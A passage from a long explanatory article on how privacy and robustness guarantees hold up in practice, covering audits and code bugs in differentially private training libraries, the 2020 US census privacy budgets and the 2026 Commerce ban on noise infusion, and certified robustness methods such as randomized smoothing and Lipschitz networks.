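| Places-365 (images) | 7.53 | 13.54 | 1.80 |
| SST-2 (text) | 3.00 | 9.80 | 3.27 |
| QNLI (text) | 3.00 | 10.60 | 3.53 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 2.99 | 11.08 | 3.70 |
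| MNLI (text) | 3.00 | 12.73 | 4.25 |

A claimed epsilon of 3 allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of 20, and an epsilon of 12.73 allows a factor of over 300,000. But nobody attacked the published models. The table shows how far the reported epsilon can be from the true one at the same settings, against the strongest attacker the definition allows. The two-thirds figure covers only two papers, which the researchers picked because of shuffling.

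For a more realistic test, Annamalai and colleagues trained small classifiers with real DP-SGD and compared three attackers. All three can see the model after every update and insert an artificial gradient for the target record, which is all the weakest can do. The second can also insert a gradient into each of the other batches, which makes the target's batch stand out, and the strongest controls every gradient. With batches of 100, a classifier that tells T-shirts from trousers had a measured epsilon of 3.46 against the second attacker, while the Poisson accounting gave 1.0. With batches of 1,000, the measured epsilon was 0.96, which is consistent with the claim.

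The researchers acknowledge that the gaps often appear only with small batches and fairly strong attackers, and that against the weakest attacker the measured epsilon stayed below the claimed one in every setting they tried. They argue that a differential privacy guarantee should hold for all settings and against the worst attacker. That seems right for anything labeled differentially private, and the claimed epsilon of 1.0 was false. But this doesn't show that someone who sees only the finished model could learn nearly as much as the stronger attackers.

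The 0.96 doesn't show that large batches are safe either, because an audit gives only a minimum for the privacy loss. Annamalai and colleagues suspect that gradients from ordinary records make the attacker's signal harder to detect in a large batch, and that about a billion runs might reveal a gap there too. They stopped at a million, which took 17 hours on four high-end graphics processors for the clothing classifier, a tiny network. Nobody can train a large language model a million times. Some methods need only one training run, but the researchers judged them too imprecise for this purpose.

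Careless shuffling weakens privacy further. Some programs shuffle only within a small buffer, so a record near the start of the file always lands in one of the first batches. Others cut the data into batches before shuffling the batches, which keeps neighbouring records together. In tests with a claimed epsilon of 0.1, these shortcuts produced measured values of 0.29 and 1.00. A search of GitHub found the second shortcut in about 290 files, compared with 10,800 that used the usual order. Those files are for training without privacy protection, but developers often build private training on top of such code.

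Audits can also test whether the proved epsilon is far too pessimistic. According to Modi and colleagues, researchers have audited DP-SGD under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker and measured values within about 30% of the proved bound. For strong attackers, then, the bound is close to the actual privacy loss. But the same paper also gives a reason to be cautious about relying on audits instead of the proof. When Modi and colleagues added a filter that removes suspicious-looking records during training, the proved epsilon stayed the same, but the measured one fell to almost zero in many tests. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the filter really improved privacy that much or whether existing audits miss some of the leakage.

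### Sampling the way the proof requires

Developers can now combine Poisson sampling with batches of a fixed size. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) draws each batch by Poisson sampling, then pads small batches with dummy records that have no effect on the model and drops random records from batches that are too large. It adapts the privacy proof to allow for the dropped records. Many computers can prepare the batches in parallel, so the dataset doesn't have to fit in one machine's memory. At the same noise level, models trained this way were about as accurate as models trained on shuffled data. With the correct privacy accounting for each method, the models trained with Poisson sampling were more accurate at small epsilons.

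Google used this approach for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD and released in September 2025, so its sampling matches the proof. Google reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. The model should therefore have learned next to nothing about a phone number that appears in only one sequence. For a phone number that appears in ten, the worst-case epsilon is 20, and Google's announcement says that the model can generally reproduce facts that many sequences contain. Google stated clearly that the guarantee covers sequences, but a reader could still mistake "differentially private language model" for a promise about people.

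VaultGemma is still an exception. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) says that most practical implementations still shuffle the data while reporting privacy figures that assume Poisson sampling. The paper lists several newer sampling schemes that are almost as convenient as shuffling and have proper privacy accounting. In one, the software assigns each record to a fixed number of randomly chosen batches.

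Better sampling won't remove the conflict between privacy and accuracy. Ertan and van Dijk prove that for one pass of M shuffled batches, either the noise level σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or the strongest attacker does much better than chance. For 10,000 batches, the threshold is about 0.23. Below it, the attacker can keep the rates of both false alarms and misses to about 27%, compared with 50% for guessing. Poisson sampling has the same limit up to a constant factor. In their experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy substantially.

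### Bugs in the arithmetic and in the code

Implementation errors are harder to spot than deliberate shortcuts such as shuffling, because everybody involved believes the code follows the proof. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed, in *On significance of the least significant bits for differential privacy*, that the usual way of generating Laplace noise on a computer broke the privacy guarantee. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so its noise generator can produce only certain values, with gaps between them. Adding the true count shifts these gaps, so a published figure with many decimal places might be possible if the true count is 412 but impossible if it is 411. Anyone who sees that figure can then rule out 411, which differential privacy does not allow at any finite epsilon.

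All four general-purpose differential privacy systems available to the public at the time were vulnerable. Mironov proposed fixing the problem by rounding the noisy result to a coarser grid, but other researchers have since found floating-point faults in implementations of two popular algorithms for synthetic data. Rounding errors also affect the tools that verify neural networks.

A decade later, in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited the open-source code for a new private training method with a claimed epsilon of 0.21. They trained models on two neighbouring datasets many thousands of times and found that the true epsilon was at least 2.79. They were 99.99999999% confident that the code broke the guarantee.

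An audit like that shows that something is wrong but not where. Cebere and colleagues designed their test of 12 open-source libraries to find the faulty line. They first run a program on one dataset and record the input, settings and output of every call to a function that adds noise. Then they run the program on a neighbouring dataset, but make each noise function return its output from the first run. Since the rest of the program receives the same noisy results, it should behave identically. If it takes a different path or uses a different setting, private data is affecting it without being protected by noise. The tool also compares the inputs to each noise function across the two runs, and if they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the program is adding too little noise. When the testers don't trust a noise function, they can run it many times and audit it separately, which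 takes much less computation than auditing the whole program.

One of the faults is a wrong variable name in SmartNoise, a toolkit from Microsoft and the OpenDP project. Its function for calculating covariances, which measure how two columns of a table vary together, caps extreme values and stores the capped table as *newdata*. It then calculates the covariance from *data*, the original table. The noise is only wide enough for capped values, so if the cap on age is 100 and someone's age is mistakenly recorded as 10,000, that record can shift the result far more than the noise can hide.

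The other faults are just as mundane. IBM's Diffprivlib calculated one sensitivity from only the lower end of a column's range, so a column running from 0 to 100 could get no noise at all. MOSTLY AI's synthetic data engine could take two noisy measurements of the same column and count only one toward epsilon, which doubles the real epsilon. Private-PGM used the wrong sensitivity for one algorithm. The original research code had the correct value, 4, and developers seem to have introduced the error when they moved the algorithm to the new package. Meta's Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, used the exact number of training records in its calculations, although its definition of neighbouring datasets makes that number private. Cebere and colleagues note that this matters mainly for small datasets.

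SmartNoise SQL, a separate tool that answers database queries, had a bug that made it too cautious. One of its accounting formulas should contain ln(1/δ), but the programmer left out the logarithm. When δ is one in a million, the term should be about 14 but comes out as a million. The formula then gives an epsilon that is far too high, so the software falls back on a simpler rule that is safe but overstates the privacy loss. The bug made users' answers less accurate than necessary but did not reduce anyone's privacy.

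The paper reports 13 violations, but its summary table has only 12 marks. The text describes a second place where MOSTLY AI's code branches on private data, which would make 13, though the paper never itemises the total. Excluding the harmless SmartNoise SQL bug would reduce the 13 to 12. Eight of the 12 libraries in the table had at least one mark, or seven without SmartNoise SQL. The other four, OpenDP, PipelineDP, JAX-Privacy and the clustering code in Google's library, had none. The text also reports a clean result for TensorFlow Privacy, which isn't in the table. Of the 21 algorithm implementations in the table, 10 had a fault. Two have two marks, although the testers said they stopped at the first bug in each implementation.

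Cebere and colleagues also fed the libraries infinite values and "not a number" entries, which can slip past the checks that cap extreme values. Only Google's library handled them correctly every time. The developers may never have promised to handle such entries, and the researchers list these results separately.

### Six versions of one algorithm

Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) examined a single method in more depth in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*. PATE-GAN, from 2019, generates synthetic data, or artificial records that resemble real ones. It splits the real data into separate portions and trains a "teacher" on each to tell real records from artificial ones. The teachers vote on each artificial record, the software adds noise to the vote, and a "student" learns only from the noisy votes. A generator then learns to produce records that the student classifies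 as real. Each person's record is in only one portion, so it can affect only one teacher, and a modest amount of noise should hide it.

The researchers examined six public implementations, three of them from members of the team that invented the method. All six leaked more information than they claimed. Two, including the code released with the original paper, have no teachers. A single network sees all the data, and the software doesn't track epsilon. In a later release from the inventors, an indexing error gives every teacher the same portion of the data. In Synthcity, a popular library, each teacher ends up seeing the whole dataset. The first release also uses ^ to mean "to the power of", but ^ is a different operation in Python, so 10 ^ 2 equals 8 instead of 100.

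The audit set epsilon to 1 and gave the attacker only the synthetic data, which is much more realistic than letting the attacker plant gradients during training. Even so, the measured epsilon was well above 1 for every implementation, both on an artificial worst-case dataset and on a real one about cervical cancer. The number of test runs limited the epsilon the audit could measure to about 4.7, even if the attacker was right every time, so the true values may be higher.

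Ganev and colleagues count 19 privacy violations. As with SmartNoise SQL, not all of them make the claimed epsilon too small. The versions from SmartNoise and the research lab Borealis AI both omit a logarithm from the accounting, which greatly overstates epsilon. This is the only violation found in the SmartNoise version, yet the attack succeeded there too. The researchers suggest the method itself may be the cause, because PATE-GAN's privacy analysis differs from that of PATE, the older method it adapts. If they are right, fixing the code wouldn't be enough, because the privacy proof would also be wrong.

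None of the six matched the accuracy reported in the original paper. The first release came within about 3% on average, but only when the researchers let it copy the exact proportions of each label from the training data. That copying is one of the 19 violations, so the published accuracy may have depended partly on a leak.

All six are versions of one algorithm, and earlier studies had found suspicious leaks in two of them. The later audit by Cebere and colleagues found no fault in several other synthetic data algorithms, including two in OpenDP.

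### Repairs

Few of these faults are documented as fixed. Ganev and colleagues wrote to the developers of all six PATE-GAN implementations in June 2024, pointing to the exact lines of code and suggesting fixes. By February 2025 nobody had fixed any of the bugs. Cebere and colleagues also reported their findings to the maintainers and set a 60-day embargo on the details, but their paper doesn't say which faults the maintainers fixed. Cebere had reported a similar problem in Opacus more than two years earlier, and it was still there.

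Meanwhile, Synthcity and SmartNoise each averaged more than 4,500 downloads a month, according to Ganev and colleagues. A company that built a product on either one could have advertised differential privacy in good faith.

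## Differential privacy in the 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau was much more open about differential privacy than Apple was. It announced an epsilon for the 2020 census before releasing the protected data and published its code. The data cover about 331 million people, and politicians use them to draw electoral districts, so the census is probably the largest public test of a formal privacy guarantee. In June 2026, less than five years after the first release, the Bureau's parent department banned the method without citing any failure of the guarantee.

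### Why the Bureau gave up swapping

Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep people anonymous in the statistics it publishes. In the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, its main defence was swapping. The Bureau picked some households at random and exchanged their locations with those of similar households elsewhere, so an outsider could never be sure that a record belonged at its listed address. The Bureau kept the details secret, but *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025) cites a purported swap rate of 2–4% for 2010.

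The Census Bureau decided that its 2010 privacy protections were too weak, partly because of an experiment on its own 2010 data. It had published so many tables that a computer could search for individual records that would reproduce them. For example, if a block has two residents with an average age of 40, and the only woman is 38, the man must be 42. The Bureau then matched the reconstructed records to an outside list of named people to link names to race and ethnicity. It found that an attacker could predict these for about 3.4 million vulnerable people, 1% of the population, with 95% accuracy. A real attacker would not know who those people were, because only the Bureau could check the predictions against the confidential records.

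Critics questioned what the experiment had shown. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* reports that the attack's precision averages 75% for 85% of respondents, and only if the attacker already knows a person's correct age, sex and address. It also reports that race and ethnicity can be inferred with substantially better precision from data protected by the new system. This is probably partly because neighbours tend to be alike. In a block where 95% of residents are white, guessing "white" for everyone is right 95% of the time, whether or not a particular resident filled in the form.

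Differential privacy permits this kind of inference, like the guess about the 85-year-old's diabetes, so a precise attack on the new data doesn't show that the guarantee failed. But the same reasoning weakens the Bureau's case against swapping, since some of the correct predictions in its experiment may also have been good guesses about neighbourhoods. Bailie and colleagues also point out that differential privacy does not directly limit the share of records an attacker can reconstruct.

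The Bureau could have kept swapping, at a much higher rate. In experiments that Bailie and colleagues cite, a swap rate of 50% protected against reconstruction about as well as the new system. But swapping on that scale distorts the data. When they tried it between counties on the 1940 census of Massachusetts, the count of owned homes in Suffolk County, which contains Boston, rose from 49,656 to 67,357.

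### Noisy counts and exact totals

The main 2020 tables came from a program called the TopDown Algorithm, which works in two stages. First, it counts people and households in many categories, at every level from the nation down to the block, and adds Gaussian noise to each count. With the noise added, some counts come out negative, and the county counts may not add up to the state count. To fix this, the second stage builds a list of fictional people and households whose totals come as close as possible to the noisy counts while obeying certain rules, such as a minimum age gap between a mother and her children. The published tables are counts of these fictional records.

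Tidying up noisy results normally doesn't reduce privacy, because anyone could do it without access to the original data. But the second stage of TopDown also forces the fictional records to match some true figures: the population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number of occupied group quarters of each type (such as nursing homes, student housing and prisons) in each block. The state populations have to be exact because they determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. The Bureau chose the other figures for operational and data-quality reasons. It also considered publishing exact block populations, but decided against it.

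A single exact figure is enough to break the standard definition of differential privacy. Take two neighbouring datasets that differ in one person, who lives in Wyoming in the first and in Montana in the second. Let S be the set of outputs that show Wyoming's population as the first dataset has it. The program produces such an output with probability 1 from the first dataset and probability 0 from the second, so the inequality becomes

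1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

No finite ε makes this true unless δ is 1, which would be no guarantee at all.

Bailie and colleagues restore the guarantee by comparing only datasets that agree on all the exact figures. They prove that TopDown satisfies this version, and that it has no finite privacy budget if the compared datasets can differ on any of those figures. Changing one resident's race doesn't affect the exact figures, so the guarantee still covers race in the usual way. Moving someone from Wyoming to Montana changes both states' totals, so the guarantee covers that move only if someone else moves in the opposite direction.

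Publishing some figures exactly is a smaller departure from differential privacy than it may seem. The original 2006 definition already compared only datasets with the same number of records, which amounts to treating the total as public. Wyoming's population reveals little about any one resident, and a passer-by can often count the houses on a block. But with enough exact figures, the guarantee becomes meaningless. If those figures determined every record, the Bureau could publish the entire census and still claim ε = 0.

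Using the same approach, Bailie and colleagues prove that one form of swapping is also differentially private, subject to a much longer list of invariants (figures kept exact), including the number of households of each size in every block. With settings that resemble those of 2010, its epsilon is at most about 19. Comparing that with the 2020 values requires comparing the invariants too. Yet a vendor could truthfully describe the method as "differentially private, subject to invariants", even though the Bureau had abandoned it as inadequate.

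### What the budgets add up to

The Bureau kept its accounts in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant that suits Gaussian noise and measures privacy loss with a number called ρ (rho). Values of ρ from separate releases add up. To convert a total into the more familiar epsilon, one picks a δ and calculates

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

Bailie and colleagues compiled the budgets for all the main releases. The table uses δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and the epsilons for the last three files follow from the same formula:

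| Release | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Redistricting file, persons | 2.56 | 17.90 |
| Redistricting file, housing units | 0.07 | 2.70 |
| Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, persons | 4.96 | 26.34 |
| Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, housing units | 7.70 | 34.33 |
| Detailed File A | 19.776 | 62.45 |
| Detailed File B | 17.79 | 58.27 |
| Supplemental file | 2.515 | 17.73 |
| All releases | 55.371 | 126.78 |

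The seven epsilons add up to about 220, but the correct total is 126.78. Each conversion to epsilon includes a margin for the chance that the noise reveals unusually much, and adding the epsilons assumes that this happens in every release at once.

The Bureau's headline figure has this flaw. In June 2021 the Census Bureau (2021) announced ε = 19.61 for the redistricting data, the sum of 17.14 for persons and 2.47 for housing units. (These figures are slightly lower than those in the table, apparently because the Bureau used a tighter conversion.) With the formula above, adding the two epsilons gives 20.60, while adding the ρ values before converting gives 18.19. The Bureau's sum was thus a valid upper limit, but it slightly overstated the privacy loss.

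The announcement gave no delta. Bailie and colleagues report that the Bureau chose 10⁻¹⁰, but Desfontaines lists 10⁻⁵. The smaller value fits the announced epsilon for persons, which would be at most 13.4 if delta were 10⁻⁵. It is also more sensible for 331 million people, since delta should be well below one divided by the population.

Even the redistricting budget is large. At ε = 19.61, an attacker's odds could in principle grow by a factor of more than 300 million, and at ε = 126.78 the worst-case limit rules out practically nothing. The Bureau had used a total of 4.5 in its early test data and 12.2 in April 2021, then raised it to 19.61 after data users asked for better figures on small places, tribal areas, and race and ethnicity. It accurately described the last increase as "exponentially higher", as the limit on the odds rose by a factor of about 1,650.

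The Bureau's stated privacy budgets partly overstate the privacy loss. Su, Su and Wang (2024), in *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private*, calculate that between 8.50% and 13.76% of the budget went unused at each of eight geographical levels, so the data have a stronger guarantee than the Bureau claimed. The Bureau also defines neighbouring datasets by replacing one person, which changes two cells of a table, while many companies add or remove one person, which changes one cell. Desfontaines notes that this difference makes the census budgets look larger by comparison.

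The choice of privacy unit weakens the guarantee. When records are missing, the Bureau fills the gaps with copies of other people's records before it adds any noise. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate person, so it protects what Bailie and colleagues call "post-imputation persons", not the actual people nearly everyone assumes it protects. For somebody whose record the Bureau copied once, they put the real total at ε = 364 or more. The same problem arises when a hospital patient has twelve rows in a dataset and the guarantee protects each row separately.

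### How the Bureau described the guarantee

In its 2021 press release, the Census Bureau promised that the algorithm would "ensure that the privacy of individuals is sufficiently protected". The press release gave the value of epsilon, showed how the Bureau had divided it, and quoted the acting director on balancing usable statistics with privacy. It did not mention the exact figures or the copied records. It also called 19.61 the "global" budget, though this covered only the first of several data releases. The eventual total was more than six times as large, but the Bureau had not yet settled the later budgets.

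Technical readers got a fuller account in the abstract of *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022), which lists the exact figures as a key feature and explains that the Bureau excluded them from the privacy accounting "as matter of policy". That sentence discloses the weakening but doesn't establish what guarantee remains. As far as Bailie and colleagues know, theirs was the first complete published proof for both stages, and it came years after the Bureau had started using the label.

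The exact figures are therefore closest to a stated approximation, disclosed in technical papers but not in the headline claim. The copied records look more like an unmet condition if "person" is read literally. Neither problem makes the claim of differential privacy meaningless, and the Bureau published enough for outsiders to find both. The size of the privacy budget, which the Bureau never hid, is the larger weakness.

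### Complaints about accuracy

Most public opposition came from people who thought the system protected privacy too much. Early tests alarmed data users, and Republican officials in Alabama sued in 2021 to block it. They later dropped the case, and states drew their maps from the noisy data, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR report.

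For redistricting, the fears seem to have been exaggerated. The Bureau found in 2021 that TopDown produced reliable statistics for all congressional and state legislative districts. MGGG's *Differential Privacy and Redistricting*, which describes research on reconstructed Texas data, reports that the noise would not stop mapmakers from balancing district populations or courts from detecting racially polarised voting. The system caused more problems for other users. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) supported the aim of stronger protection but found that the system had substantially delayed the data, led to sizable cutbacks in what the Bureau published and impaired the quality of some of it. Users also found contradictions between the tables of people and those of housing units, which the Bureau reduced by using more of the privacy budget but could not remove.

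America First Legal, a group co-founded by the White House aide Stephen Miller, brought a second legal challenge in Florida in September 2025 on behalf of young Republicans. The suit challenged differential privacy and the Bureau's way of filling in missing data on group quarters. The plaintiffs argued that these methods had undercounted Florida and cost it two House seats, according to the Associated Press' *GOP effort to add House seats in Florida through census lawsuit* (2026). The Bureau adds no noise to state totals, which complicates the privacy guarantee but also means that differential privacy could not have cost Florida a seat.

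A three-judge court dismissed the suit on 3 February 2026 because the plaintiffs had waited too long. They filed a new complaint two weeks later, and the court dismissed it on 7 July for lack of standing, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. The new complaint concerns only the methods for filling in missing data. On appeal, the Trump administration's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal. In late October the Court scheduled the case for its 13 November conference, according to the docket in *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026).

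### The 2026 ban

By then the Department of Commerce had ended the use of differential privacy in new census products without a court ruling requiring it. Its order of 4 June 2026, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The central sentence reads, "Noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product." The agencies must instead prefer coarsening (rounding figures or grouping them into broader categories) and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

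In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau interprets the ban as also covering swapping and synthetic data, so it can't simply return to its 2010 method. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, compare the new rules to the 1980 census standards, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

The order also rules out differential privacy in nearly any form, because ordinary rounding is not random. If the Bureau rounds to the nearest ten, a true count of 414 always becomes 410 and 415 always becomes 420, so one person can change the published figure with certainty, and the inequality fails as it did for Wyoming. Rounded tables may still protect people well in practice, but they have no finite epsilon under the standard definition. The Bureau can still use randomised rounding for some products if one of its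 committees approves it, but not for the 2030 census.

The order contains little explanation beyond making accurate and objective information a "primary objective". A Commerce spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but did not answer a request for examples. Bureau officials have argued publicly that noise erodes trust because the techniques are hard to explain, according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026). George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said the aim was to "disseminate more or less what it's collected".

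These objections are about the accuracy lost in exchange for the guarantee, and the National Academies' findings give them some support. They do not show that the guarantee was false or that the Bureau concealed the trade-off. Nick Hart, head of the non-profit Data Foundation, has a better complaint about how the Bureau presented the guarantee. In *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026), he argues that Bureau staff long treated the choice of epsilon as technical when it was a policy decision about how much risk to accept. The mathematics can show what a given epsilon allows, but the public has to decide whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy.

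The Department did not let the public comment before the order took effect. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) called this apparently unprecedented. Five organisations of researchers and data users warned in the Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that the order would mean less privacy, less usable data or both. John Abowd, who had led the adoption of differential privacy, told NPR that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically". He expected most political mapmakers to find the resulting redistricting data unusable. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users said the Bureau might have to stop publishing data for counties with only a few hundred people.

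The order does not change the published 2020 data, and the Bureau's leaders said in August that they were not discontinuing any products. But the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026) reported an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey, the Bureau's main source of detailed local statistics between censuses. The Bureau expects to finish changing that survey's methods by 2029 and is looking for alternatives to noise for County Business Patterns. Some employment statistics will still include noise for now because about a dozen states require it as a condition of sharing their data.

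The Bureau plans to release test data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Hart says one unanswered question is how the Bureau will measure disclosure risk once it no longer has an epsilon to calculate.

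## Certified robustness and what a certificate covers

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change a published result. Certified robustness similarly limits how much a small change to a single input, such as a photograph, can affect a classifier's answer. One early method of computing certificates, from 2019, used differential privacy directly. A certificate covers less than its name suggests, and researchers disagree about whether it makes a system more secure.

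Researchers turned to certificates because attackers kept defeating ordinary defences. Cullen and colleagues describe how defenders trained classifiers to resist attacks that alter an image in a single step, so attackers switched to several steps. Defenders then tried a technique called defensive distillation, and attackers broke that too. A certificate avoids this cycle because it covers every alteration up to a stated size, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

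### Randomised smoothing

The most widely used way to certify large classifiers is randomised smoothing, which replaces a single answer with a vote. The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For a photograph of a stop sign, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the photograph, often 10,000, and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy.
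2. Run the classifier on each copy and count the votes for each class.
3. From the count, calculate p, a lower bound on the winning class's true probability, meaning the share of votes it would get from an endless supply of noisy copies. The calculation allows for luck in the draw, and the bound is correct with a probability of at least 99.9%.
4. If p is above 0.5, calculate the certified radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

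The radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.84 into about 1, and 0.99 into 2.33. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified classifiers, give the reason the formula works. If an attacker moves the photograph by a distance d, the noisy copies of the old and new versions largely overlap, so the vote can't change much. At worst, the move lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by d/σ. The winning class can't lose its majority until that number reaches zero, so the attacker has to move the photograph by at least σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

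Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and about 9,930 of the 10,000 votes are for "stop sign". Then p is 0.99 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of 1.16 spread evenly comes to 1.16/√150,528, or 0.003 per value. That is about three-quarters of one level on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. An attacker could also concentrate the change in one place, but turning a single pixel from black to white takes a distance of 1.73, which the certificate doesn't cover.

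More votes for the same answer would increase the radius only a little. Even if all 10,000 copies produce the same answer, p is 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2 times σ, or 1.6 in this example. A much larger radius requires more noise, which makes the photograph harder to recognise.

The guarantee is explicitly approximate, since the system may abstain and each certificate has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that this error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses and that lowering it would take many more noisy copies. Repeated attempts do increase the risk: an attacker who submits the same image 1,000 times, with fresh draws each time, could have up to a 63% chance of getting a false certificate. But lowering the rate requires only a modest tradeoff. With a unanimous vote, cutting the failure probability to one in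 a million either reduces the radius from 1.6 to 1.5 or takes about twice as many copies to keep the same radius. Neither change can bring the probability to zero.

A less obvious condition is that the certificate covers the voting system, not the classifier inside it. If a company certified its product with 10,000 votes but answered customers with a single run of the classifier, the certificate would not cover those answers. A company might be tempted to do this because voting takes much more computation. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, needed 14 seconds to certify one small image on a high-end graphics card. An answer without a certified radius needs perhaps 100 votes, which is still 100 times the computation of a single run.

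Sun and colleagues also show how to relax a condition without losing the guarantee. The standard proof assumes the same noise level σ for every image, although some images would get a larger certified radius with more noise and others with less. Choosing the best σ for each image would break the proof, because an attacker's small change to the image might also change the choice of σ. Sun and colleagues prove, with proofs checked in Lean, that σ only has to stay constant within the certified radius. They then certify the choice of σ with a second vote and give each vote half of the permitted failure probability. This increases certification time from 14 seconds to 22.6. Developers who shuffled their training data but reported privacy figures for Poisson sampling did not do the equivalent work of proving that their guarantee still held under the changed condition.

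*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the voting in randomized smoothing with a calculation on a simplified, locally linear version of the network. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast and describes the result as "statistically sound". A certificate for the simplified network applies to the real one only if the proof also limits the difference between them.

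### Bound propagation and Lipschitz networks

Bound propagation starts with the range of values each input could take and calculates the possible range after every layer of the network. It involves no votes and no failure probability.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, and an attacker who can move each of them up or down by 0.1. Then x lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and y between 0.3 and 0.5. The first layer calculates two values:

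- a = x + y, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2
- b = x − y, which lies between 0 and 0.4

Suppose the network outputs "stop sign" whenever a − b − 0.5 is positive. The method combines the lowest a with the highest b to get 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so it can't certify the answer. But the answer is safe, because a − b equals 2y, which is never below 0.6, so the final score is never below 0.1. The method's bound is too low because the lowest a requires x = 0.5 and the highest b requires x = 0.7, which can't both be true. The method is still sound, because it didn't certify anything false, but this kind of slack tends to build up from layer to layer. In a deep network, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

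Exact methods avoid the slack in approximate bounds by considering cases separately. Many networks set negative values to zero, and every neuron that could fall on either side of zero can double the number of cases. The exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, cite a 2021 competition in which leading tools needed as much as five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of instances on a small network. Approximate methods are faster, but they usually need a specially trained network, and they take more time and memory as the network gets larger.

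Lipschitz networks are designed to limit how fast their scores can change. In the usual version, no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so moving an image by some distance can't move the network's scores by more than that. The certified radius is the winning score's lead over the runner-up divided by √2, and calculating it takes a single run of the network. A large lead doesn't protect a prediction unless something limits how fast the lead can shrink. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same small photograph. The ordinary one had a lead of 10.2 but lost it after a change of about 0.07, while the Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24.

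### Accuracy on standard tests

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right and certifies to a given radius. The table shows recent results for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 photograph categories. The smoothing results come from Sun and colleagues' tests of an earlier method, which cleans up each noisy copy with an image-generating model before classifying it. The Lipschitz results are Hu and colleagues' own.

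| Test | Method | Accuracy with no change | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 0.5 | 64.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 1.0 | 52.4% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, trained for a larger radius | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 0.5 | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
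| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reported 59% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.22. Randomized smoothing now certifies a larger share of images at more than twice that radius. At a radius of 1, its certified accuracy is also more than double that of the Lipschitz network. Part of this gap arises because the Lipschitz network's guarantee has no failure probability, although the two systems also differ in design and training. Certification by smoothing is so slow that studies tend to use at most 1,000 test images, which leaves a sampling error of about three percentage points.

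These radii are small. A change of 0.14 spread evenly over a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image alters each colour value by about two-thirds of a grey level. More training data helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%.

Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy under any attack within the radius, if images of different classes are at least two radii apart and no permitted change alters the correct answer. So the ImageNet classifier with 64.4% certified accuracy should classify at least about that share of images correctly, even against the best possible attack of size 0.5. The result holds only for images like those in the test set, and it applies to them as a group, so it doesn't guarantee that the answer for any particular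 image is right.

### Wrong answers with valid certificates

Calculating certified accuracy requires the correct answers, which researchers have for test images but a deployed system does not.

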